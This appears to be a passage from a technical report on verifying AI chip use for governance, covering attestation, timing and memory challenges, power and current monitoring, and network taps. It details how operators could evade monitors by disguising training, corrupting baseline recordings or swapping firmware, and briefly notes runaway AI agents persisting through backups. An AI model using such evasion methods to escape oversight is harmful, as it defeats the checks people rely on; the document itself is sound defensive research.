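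The same protection could let a verifier test an AI model during an inspection without seeing its weights, and without showing the operator the test questions, so the operator couldn't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

In everyday cloud use, however, confidential computing makes verification harder. A cloud company that can't read its customers' work can't confirm what they say about it, so its declaration is only as reliable as theirs. A network tap on an encrypted link would record data that nobody outside can read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and fine-grained timing by design. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the decryption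 keys only to computers that the operator oversees, if the hardware allows it, and otherwise not using confidential computing in regular operation. Customers with sensitive data might well refuse to go without it.

An H100 still leaks some information with confidential computing on. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in its control-register space from outside the protected area, and 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code. They couldn't establish what most of these reveal, because Nvidia doesn't document them. They also found that messages between the driver and GPU had encrypted contents but mostly readable headers, which let the host follow the progress of commands. They reported their findings to Nvidia. A verifier shouldn't rely on such leaks for monitoring, because the vendor has good reason to close them.

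The number of operators who turn the feature on will depend partly on how much it slows their jobs. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200s.

| Job | Slowdown with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
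| Running a model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. The delay comes from communication, since every instruction sent to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions at each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Sending the instructions as one bundle removes most of that delay. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encrypting that traffic reduces bandwidth by 10–18%.

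Asad and Grunseid's figures for well-configured use agree with the claim in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that confidential mode keeps 98% of normal performance. But the figures cover only a single server. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and the network card, so a training run across hundreds of servers might lose considerably more performance. Asad and Grunseid measured only how much performance the protection takes away and did not test whether it works.

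### Firmware that reports on itself

Baker and colleagues point out that this process is circular. Firmware helps measure and report firmware, so a malicious version might report the approved values instead of its own. The staged start-up limits the problem because each stage is checked before it runs, but someone who controls an early stage can still falsify the record of everything that follows. They still expect attestation to catch the less sophisticated alterations. To catch the others, a verifier may need to open some chips and scan the memory that holds the first-stage code.

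Attestation also depends heavily on the vendor. Nvidia puts the secret into the chip, signs the firmware and draws up the approved values. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* says that the company's cloud services store those values, compare reports with them and handle revocations. According to Nvidia, the attestation service also records each user's internet address and the GPU's unique identity, so the company could see which chips an inspector was checking. Intel runs an independent verifier for the server's main processor, but Nvidia's service still compares the GPU's report with Nvidia's values.

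A bank that rents Nvidia chips already relies on Nvidia, so it loses little by also taking the company's word about them. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be relying on an American company's word about chips that Americans run. The Megaspeed case raises the same problem, though it involves no foreign inspector.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the dependence on the vendor:

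- The verifier could take over the authority to approve firmware, with the vendor's signing key revoked. This would give the verifier a say over every update, which operators may find hard to accept.
- Operator and verifier could produce the approved values together, by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment and recording the hashes, so that neither would need the vendor's list.
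- Chip makers could publish the designs of their security features and move them into a small, separate module. Nvidia's GPUs lack one and use a processor with broader duties, which gives reviewers more to check.

Changing the hardware would take years. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the read-only start-up code lasts for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The record so far doesn't suggest that existing chips are good enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. But some products have improved a great deal, and publicly known methods for breaking into iPhones now work only on phones with years-old software.

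Researchers with physical access to servers have broken some of the protected environments that confidential computing relies on. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia considers advanced physical attacks out of scope, along with attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. That may be reasonable for a customer mainly worried about a hacker or a curious employee, but in an inspection the suspect is the operator, who has the machines in its own building for years and can take them apart in private.

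### Checking that approved firmware stays in place

Even an honest report covers only one start-up. An operator could pass an inspection, restart the chip with different firmware, and change it back before the next visit. Baker and colleagues list several ways to make this harder:

- A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off. Hardware vendors have tried this before, but their versions had exploitable flaws.
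- A counter built into the chip could go up by one in every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector who found the same number on two visits would know that it hadn't. Chips would need new circuitry for this.
- The verifier could leave a secret value in the chip's working memory. A restart erases that memory, so a chip that can still return the value has been running since the last visit. The method relies on system software that keeps the value hidden from the operator.
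- The verifier could demand a signed report at random times, with a deadline too short for anyone to switch the firmware back.
- Meters outside the chip could check that it has been running continuously.

Random requests can be effective even when fairly rare. If they arrive independently at an average of one every *m* minutes, the chance that an operator gets through *L* minutes without one is *e*^(−*L*/*m*). With a request every ten minutes on average, someone who ran altered firmware for an hour would have a chance of *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of receiving no request in that time. But the verifier needs a connection to the chip, which a site cut off from outside networks for security may not allow.

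Approved chips can also work alongside unapproved ones. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which some chips keep proper records while others secretly send them instructions or exchange data with them. As a defence, they suggest that each chip require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them.

### Timing and memory challenges

Another approach doesn't need the vendor's keys. The verifier gives the chip a task that only a chip of that type, with enough free capacity, could finish in time. If the answer is wrong or late, the chip may be busy with something else. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues published tests of four such challenges on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older, smaller T4. They designed the challenges for the worst case, in which the verifier can't trust the server or the GPU.

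Three of the challenges are timed computations. The first is a trial-and-error search for an input whose hash falls below a given limit. The second is a long series of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten it. The third is based on multiplying large matrices, which occupies the same circuits as AI work. Each challenge uses a fresh random number to prevent the operator from preparing answers in advance.

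The verifier can check the matrix challenge with little computation. In an example challenge, the chip multiplies matrices *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns, and returns *C*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which avoids multiplying the two matrices. A wrong answer has at most a one-half chance of passing one test and at most about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. The five tests take roughly 1/2,000 of the chip's arithmetic.

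All three slowed down when the chip was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. On the T4, for example, a model using 9 GB of memory delayed the hash search more than one using 2 GB. But search times vary widely by chance, so the verifier needs many of them to draw a conclusion. The squaring times were much more regular. Running any of the three continuously uses extra power and slows the operator's legitimate work.

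The fourth challenge tests memory. In its purest form, the verifier fills all of a chip's memory with random data and later asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a hidden program can fit only by displacing some of it, and the chip then can't return all the data in time.

Monfared and colleagues built a version that can run beside other work. They filled 60 GB of the H100's 80 GB of memory with a block of random data. At random moments, at most two minutes apart, the verifier sent a new number, and the chip had to compute a hash from the block and the number. If the block had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the chip had to fetch the data over a much slower connection. Over 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time, which made the move easy to detect. A 72-billion-parameter model, too big to fit alongside the block, pushed part of the block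 out and also caused a visible delay.

Suppose an operator wants to run an undeclared model that needs 40 GB. Only 20 GB are free beside the block, so the operator has to move out 20 GB of the random data. If the delay grows in proportion to the amount moved, the chip will answer about 350 × 20/60 ≈ 117 milliseconds late. An undeclared job that runs for more than two minutes will meet at least one challenge. If the model needs only 21 GB, the operator has to move just 1 GB, and the delay falls to about 6 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. A model that fits into 20 GB, which is enough for nearly 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, causes no delay of this kind.

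The verifier can close this gap with a larger block, but that also leaves less memory for the declared work. Few AI developers would give up three-quarters of a chip's memory for long. Memory challenges therefore seem less suited to monitoring a chip in normal use than to showing that it is idle, for instance under an agreement to suspend training or during a brief stop for inspection.

Another GPU could also answer in the chip's place. Monfared and colleagues add a test based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, but it identifies only the GPU model, so it can't distinguish one H100 from another. The verifier can make substitution expensive by giving every chip a different block and challenging them all at once. An operator who wanted to free 1,000 chips would then need about 1,000 others of the same type, each holding one of the blocks.

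Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a late answer and report no false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal on a large fleet. If each chip in a fleet of 4,096 accelerators received one challenge a minute on average, the fleet would answer about 5.9 million a day. If one honest answer in 10,000 came late, the verifier would have to investigate about 590 false alarms a day. It could choose to act only when the same chip answered late repeatedly, but it would then miss shorter jobs.

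These challenges also can't replace attestation, because a chip with altered firmware could pass all of them if the alteration used little memory and time.

### What wiping and reinstalling removes

A verifier that can't tell whether a server's software has been altered can ask the operator to erase and reinstall it. Staff cut the power to clear the working memory, erase the disks, and install an operating system and driver from copies that both sides have checked. This removes the old programs and anything hidden among them. It also replaces the firmware for the GPU's managing processor if that firmware comes with the driver, which Gu and colleagues found is typically the case on the H100.

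Other firmware sits in memory chips on the individual components, and erasing a disk doesn't touch it.

| Component | Does wiping the disks replace it? | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, driver and programs | Yes | Install from checked copies |
| Firmware of the GPU's managing processor | Usually, with the new driver | Attest the GPU |
| VBIOS on the GPU card | No | Attest the GPU, and reinstall the VBIOS if it fails |
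| Network card and switch firmware | No | Check each device against its own approved values |
| Management controller and motherboard firmware | No | Attest or reinstall it separately, where the maker supports this |
| Start-up code in the GPU's read-only memory | No, and no update can change it | Physically examine a sample |

Each component needs its own check because a GPU's report covers only the GPU. A wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that Nvidia publishes separate approved values for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, can provide similar evidence. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card's certificates contain hashes of its hardware configuration, the first changeable code it runs and the firmware it runs afterwards.

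The order of the work matters because one altered component can reinfect another. The management controller is the most worrying, since it can install firmware on other parts of the server. If staff reinstall everything else first, an altered controller could undo their work. They should reinstall the controller's firmware first, preferably from a computer outside the server, and attest the GPU and network devices last. Each server is out of service during this work, so the total downtime across a fleet can be substantial.

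Wiping a server would probably do more against runaway AI agents than against a dishonest operator. An agent that has taken over the server loses its running processes and any files on the local disks, but copies of its code or model weights may remain on shared storage, in backups or on other machines. Restoring the server from a backup made after the break-in may bring the agent back.

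## Detecting undeclared work from power and current

A chip can pass every firmware check and still do undeclared work. A verifier can measure the chip's electricity use to find out what it is doing, because every operation uses energy and different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. Unlike the timing and memory challenges, measuring takes no capacity away from the operator's jobs, and the verifier never handles the operator's code or data.

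### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. When many chips train one model, each handles part of the batch, so they must exchange results before updating the weights. Power falls during the exchange because much of the arithmetic hardware is idle. Then all the chips start the next step together.

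In large training runs this cycle takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a mathematical model of the cycle by Ko and Zhu, who took its parameters from published measurements. In this model, computation fills 55–80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips in a cluster draw 7 MW while computing, the load falls and rises by about 2 MW every second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

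Serving a model to users makes power rise and fall at many frequencies at once, not at one regular beat. Requests arrive at random and differ in length, and the software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step.

The rhythm is much fainter on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, it changed the power by only about 0.4%. A fast probe close to the chip can detect another sign of training, the short low-power phase when the chip updates the weights. The speed of this phase depends mainly on memory, so the arithmetic circuits are partly idle.

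A verifier can therefore measure in three places:

| Where | Typical readings per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 1 | The operator's software passes on the readings |
| Probe around the chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million | Someone has to open the server and fit a probe for each chip |
| Meter on the supply to a row or site | 2 to 20 | Many jobs share one reading |

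### Classifiers trained on forbidden work

The most common approach is to record many examples of training and of other work, then use them to teach a program to tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip is. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects similar readings.

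Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed disguises for training workloads and retrained the classifier to detect them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had examples of. To estimate how well it would detect a new one, they left each of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on the missing family.

In the last round, the evading side could study the classifier's inner workings. Its disguises escaped the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on the other disguises from that round, the classifier caught 43–87% of the ones it had not seen. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% for every disguise. That is encouraging for rules on large-scale training, which always uses many chips.

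All of these numbers hold only if the readings are honest, and an operator that controls the server could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Their method is closer to practical use for a neocloud that wants to check its customers, because a customer normally can't alter readings that the neocloud collects.

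A verifier can measure current with its own probe instead of relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current, around the power cable of one H200. They recorded five seconds at a time, at 10 million readings a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A two-stage classifier first separated AI work from other computing, then training from inference (running a finished model). It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data.

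Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier given examples of three disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. It detected the hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time, because the weight update took up about 1% of the recording and hardly affected measurements averaged over five seconds. They added a second test that looks for the brief dip in current during the update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They tuned this test to cause no extra false alarms on their own recordings, so that result is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag other work. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28–69%.

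The study has limits that matter for inspections. It covers a single GPU, and its inference recordings capture only prompt processing, not the word-by-word generation of answers that follows. The H200 model tested is also a plug-in card with its own power cable, while an accelerator mounted directly on a server's board may have no separate cable to put a coil around.

Operators may also object to such a fast probe because its readings could expose private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from hardware to recover a model's structure and weights, or the text that users had typed. The two sides could agree on a slower probe, since cutting the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original lowered accuracy only from about 97% to 95%. However, Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how much an attacker could still recover from a slower probe's readings.

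### Checking against recordings of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart proposed a different approach, in which the verifier records the operator's permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flags anything that departs from the recordings. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work to build the monitor. Evasion should also be harder than with a classifier, because hidden work has to closely resemble the operator's declared work, not just look unlike training.

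Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200, also with a coil around the power cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and idling, all with a small language model of 168 million parameters. He trained a program on these recordings to score how unusual any five seconds of current were. He then set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of separate recordings of declared work exceeded. The monitor computed a new score every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were above the threshold.

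To test the monitor, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in ordinary serving. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the alarm was mostly off between episodes, but he left them out of the median.

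An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI computing, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier trained on the same GPU raised no alarm. The monitor's alarms were correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but they would waste inspectors' time under one that restricts only training.

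Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method and data to his own recordings, including three runs in which training shared the chip with serving. A classifier trained only on Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings missed one of these runs. One also trained on their disguised runs detected all three, but it labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version was less accurate than the original even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data.

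A classifier that Kimpson trained on the monitored GPU, with the declared work among its examples, also found all 188 episodes, so the comparison doesn't show that classifiers are worse in general. Including the work this operator actually does in the recordings seems to matter most, and both approaches can do this if the operator gives the verifier access.

### Incomplete and corrupted recordings

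One part of the recordings trains the program to recognize normal work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. Mistakes in either part can ruin the monitor, but only some of them are visible.

If inspectors forget to record a whole kind of declared work, the program scores it as unusual whenever it occurs. Kimpson tested this by recording only text generation. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless but also made the failure obvious.

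A corrupted recording has the opposite effect. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording. If the training gets into the part that defines normal work, the program learns to treat training as normal. If it gets into the part that sets the threshold, its high scores raise the threshold enough that hidden training falls below it. In both cases declared work still scores low, so the monitor raises no alarms and appears to be working well.

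A small amount of training mixed into the declared work can corrupt the threshold. Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to 340 pieces of declared work, about 5% of the total, and detection of the hardest hidden run fell from 100% to zero. Detection failed because a threshold set at the top 5% of scores lands among the training scores once they make up about 5% of the set.

An honest mistake can have the same result. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that define normal work but included it in the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms.

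Inspectors can look for silent failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The monitor with the corrupted threshold would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training even though it missed the harder run. So the test job has to be about as hard to detect as the work inspectors are worried about, and they still need examples of disguised training to design it.

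Controlling how the recordings are made is better protection. Inspectors could have the server's software reinstalled from checked copies just before recording and watch what runs. They also need to record on several days. Checking against recordings from a single session flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that session. An operator that serves dozens of models would need recordings of each, and Kimpson did not test how the work of making them grows with the size of the declaration.

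### False alarms across a fleet

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector ten minutes to investigate, about 190 inspectors would have to be working at all times.

That average is the same whether or not errors on different chips are independent, but the timing of the alarms changes. Independent errors would give between about 1,070 and 1,200 alarms in most hours. Errors with a common cause, such as a software update across a whole hall, would produce bursts of alarms that might overwhelm the inspectors.

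A single alarm is also weak evidence for any rate. It came while the chip was idle, which it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The chip spent less than half an hour serving, and the absence of false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate while serving of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour across the fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would also raise many false alarms. With an error rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag about 300 of the 10,000 GPUs in each round of checks if none were training. A stricter threshold would lower that number but miss more training.

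Pooling the alarms from several chips helps a great deal, because large-scale training runs on many chips at once and most random errors don't. Suppose inspectors respond only when at least three of the eight GPUs in a server raise an alarm in the same minute. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the chance *p* that a given GPU raises one in a given minute is about 0.19%. The chance for a server is then roughly:

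56 × *p*³ ≈ 0.00004%

The 56 is the number of ways to choose three GPUs out of eight. With 1,250 servers, this gives one false alarm about every 35 hours.

Unlike the average, this result depends heavily on the GPUs' errors being independent. GPUs in the same server share cooling and often work on the same job, so their errors are likely to coincide, which would make the real figure higher. Kimpson tested only one GPU, so the size of the increase is not yet known. The rule would also miss undeclared work on one or two chips.

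### Metering a whole site

A meter on the supply to a whole site measures the combined power draw of all its chips, so the verifier needs one device instead of thousands and never has to open a server. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach with simulated data for a site with one main job, which accounts for 90% of the peak computing power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The detector has to determine whether the main job is training or serving.

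A simple test would look for a steady beat at one frequency. Real training speeds up and slows down, however, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips overheat or network links get congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a changing frequency. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each piece. It then searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

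*score* = average of (*strength of the chosen frequency* − *size of the jump from the previous piece*)

The penalty for jumps lets the path follow a slow drift but stops it from jumping between random peaks. With moderate drift, the fixed-frequency test caught 23% of training runs, while the tracking method caught all of them. With extreme drift, the tracking method caught 96%, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording.

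A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter that stores one reading every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm of the power draw.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would set off about three alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining evidence over time. For each period they calculate *p*, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high. They convert it into a factor of 1/(2√*p*), multiply the factors together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical period with a *p* of 50% multiplies the total by about 0.7. A period with a *p* of 1% multiplies it by 5, so five such periods in a row are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training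 run, the method gave three false alarms.

They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm at various strengths, 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of recordings, but the combined test caught 44% of the runs using it within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would escape detection however long the verifier watched.

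In a small experiment, the most effective disguise for a training run required 93% more computing to reach the same quality of model. Another strong disguise required 267% more, and the combined test still detected every run that used it within six hours. These figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters, and careful tuning lowered the 93% to 81%, so they are at best a rough guide to how much extra computing a frontier developer would need. An increase near 90% would still mean using almost twice as many chips or running for almost twice as long, and either would give the other layers of verification more to detect.

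The simulation has weaknesses that only measurements at a real site can resolve. Ko and Zhu could not check their model of training against measurements from whole facilities, because companies keep those private. They did not model serving, so Kimpson and colleagues based a model on how serving software works, without checking it against real power data. If real serving is more regular than Kimpson and colleagues assumed, false alarms will be more common.

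Some work other than training also has a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and user requests that arrive in regular waves. Three detectors that used more features than the tracker flagged all five as training at least 97% of the time. A verifier would need a list of known regular loads at each site, and an operator that knew the list might try to exploit it.

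Data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from power swings, and a large enough store would keep a meter on the grid side from detecting the rhythm. The verifier can put a second meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

The rhythm is also of little use at a site where training is allowed. A frontier developer that openly trains one model will produce it all year, and a second, undeclared run would be hard to distinguish from the declared one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also makes training harder to tell apart from serving. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large fraction of this kind of training consists of inference, and considers a case in which only 5% of the computing calculates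 updates to the model. A detector that separates training from serving could easily label most of the chips in such a project as serving.

### How much hidden work an energy total can rule out

Even when power readings no longer show what kind of work a site is running, the amount of energy it uses might still reveal undeclared work. If a site used more energy than its declared work needs, something else must have been running. A second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates how much hidden work could escape this test even with a perfect meter.

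Undeclared work is hard to detect from total energy use because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Measurements on an A100 ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the same 16-bit arithmetic. A verifier that sees only the total must allow for the declared work having used energy at the high end of the range. If it actually used less, the difference could have powered undeclared work.

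Two things limit the hidden work, the energy that this uncertainty leaves over and the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out is the smaller of:

- energy: [*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.132] / 0.51
- time: 2 × (1 − *h*)

Here 0.132 is the uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't computing, and 0.51 is the lowest measured energy for a hidden operation. The 2 is there because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most work the chip could have done in the declared format.

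This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used equal energy, one with hidden work and one without. They managed to hide work that used 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even the lower figure is too high for an energy total to be a sufficient check by itself.

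More information makes the test much stronger. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work really needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as in two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
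| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The lower figures are much less certain than the top one. Re-running the work helps only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because voltage changes with speed. Without the speed, the bound stays at about 1. No one has yet deployed a trustworthy way to measure it from outside, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. The step from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a violator would want to run, which a meter can't confirm.

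All the measurements come from A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the formula to a whole facility, where an operator could distribute work unevenly between chips. If the best figure of 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 chips, hidden work equal to the full output of 590 chips could go unnoticed. At 0.41, the hidden work could equal the output of 4,100 chips.

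## Network taps and re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can test an operator's claims about what its chips computed by recording some of the data that passes between machines and repeating part of the declared work to see whether the results match. This is a more direct test than metering power, which can't confirm those claims.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out an early version for training. Each chip's firmware copies the model weights from the chip's memory at random times, about once every ten days, and keeps a hash of the copy for inspectors. The operator keeps a transcript of the training, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors then test whether the training in the transcript would have produced the copied weights. A false transcript should be hard to write because the weights are a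 very long list of numbers that depends on nearly everything that happened during training.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors repeat only parts of it. Shavit's scheme also relies on firmware inside the operator's own chips to save accurate records. With a network tap, a separate device that both sides have examined does the recording.

### Where a tap can sit

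The fastest links join a chip to its memory and to the other chips in its server, carrying terabytes (trillions of bytes) a second. A tap there would capture nearly everything the chip receives and sends, but Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to add. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, is proprietary, and the memory shares a package with the processor, so adding a tap would require modifying or replacing some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

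Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, about a tenth as much as the links between chips inside a server. They also rely more on open standards and replaceable parts, such as network cards and switches. A tap on these links can't record what the eight chips in one server exchange among themselves, so it might pick up hardly any traffic from an undeclared job that fits into a single server.

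In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, which carry far less data than the cables inside it. By their deliberately high estimate, 100,000 GPUs answering users' questions would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, less than a single link between servers can carry.

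The traffic inside a data centre is too large to store in full. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, or at least 8,640 drives a day. The tap therefore has to keep random samples. If it kept one part in 100,000 of the traffic on a 100-gigabyte-a-second link, a drive would last more than eleven days.

Storing all the traffic that crosses the site boundary is feasible. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,260 petabytes of it a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and compression would considerably reduce the amount of data to store.

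### The check, step by step

1. The operator declares the code, data and results of each job, and which chips ran it and when.
2. The taps record random samples of the traffic. Inside a data centre, these include kernels, the small compiled programs that tell a chip what to calculate.
3. The verifier picks pieces of the declared work at random. Because the taps have already recorded samples or hashes of the traffic, the operator can't safely change its account afterwards.
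4. The operator sends the code and data for those pieces to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides accept as secure.
5. The cluster re-runs the pieces and compares the results with the declaration and the recorded traffic.
6. The verifier investigates any mismatch.

For training, a piece of work to re-run is the stretch between two saved versions of the weights. For a model that answers users, it is a random selection of their prompts. Many scientific programs, such as physics simulations, also save their state from time to time and can be checked in the same way.

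If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If 5% are false, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. These figures assume that re-running a false record always exposes it, and that undeclared work leaves a false record to find.

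A trusted cluster of 100 chips could re-run about 1% of the work of a 10,000-chip fleet, if its chips were equally fast and efficient. The cluster would need 100 minutes to re-run one minute of training on the whole fleet. Checking generated text is typically three to five times as fast as generating it word by word, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all of it at once.

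A mismatch doesn't prove a violation, because it may come from a faulty chip, a missing setting or the wrong software version. A sensible first step is to re-run the sample on the same model of chip with the exact settings the operator recorded, and to ask for an explanation only if the mismatch remains.

### Small differences between honest runs

Running the same program twice often produces slightly different numbers, even when the provider is honest, because computers round their results and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing together. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different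 text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

A verifier that insisted on identical text would therefore accuse honest operators. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far an answer departs from what the declared model should have written. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software usually adds random noise, so that answers vary, and picks the token with the highest total:

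*total* = *score* + *temperature* × *noise*

The temperature sets how much the noise affects the choice of token. A formula generates the noise from a number called the seed, so the verifier can reproduce the noise if both sides know the seed. The verifier runs the prompt and the operator's answer through its own copy of the model and, at each position, finds the token with the highest total of model score and noise. If the operator's token differs, the verifier records how much lower its total is. Rounding should change which token ranks highest only when two tokens are nearly tied, whereas a different model should produce larger gaps more often. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware.

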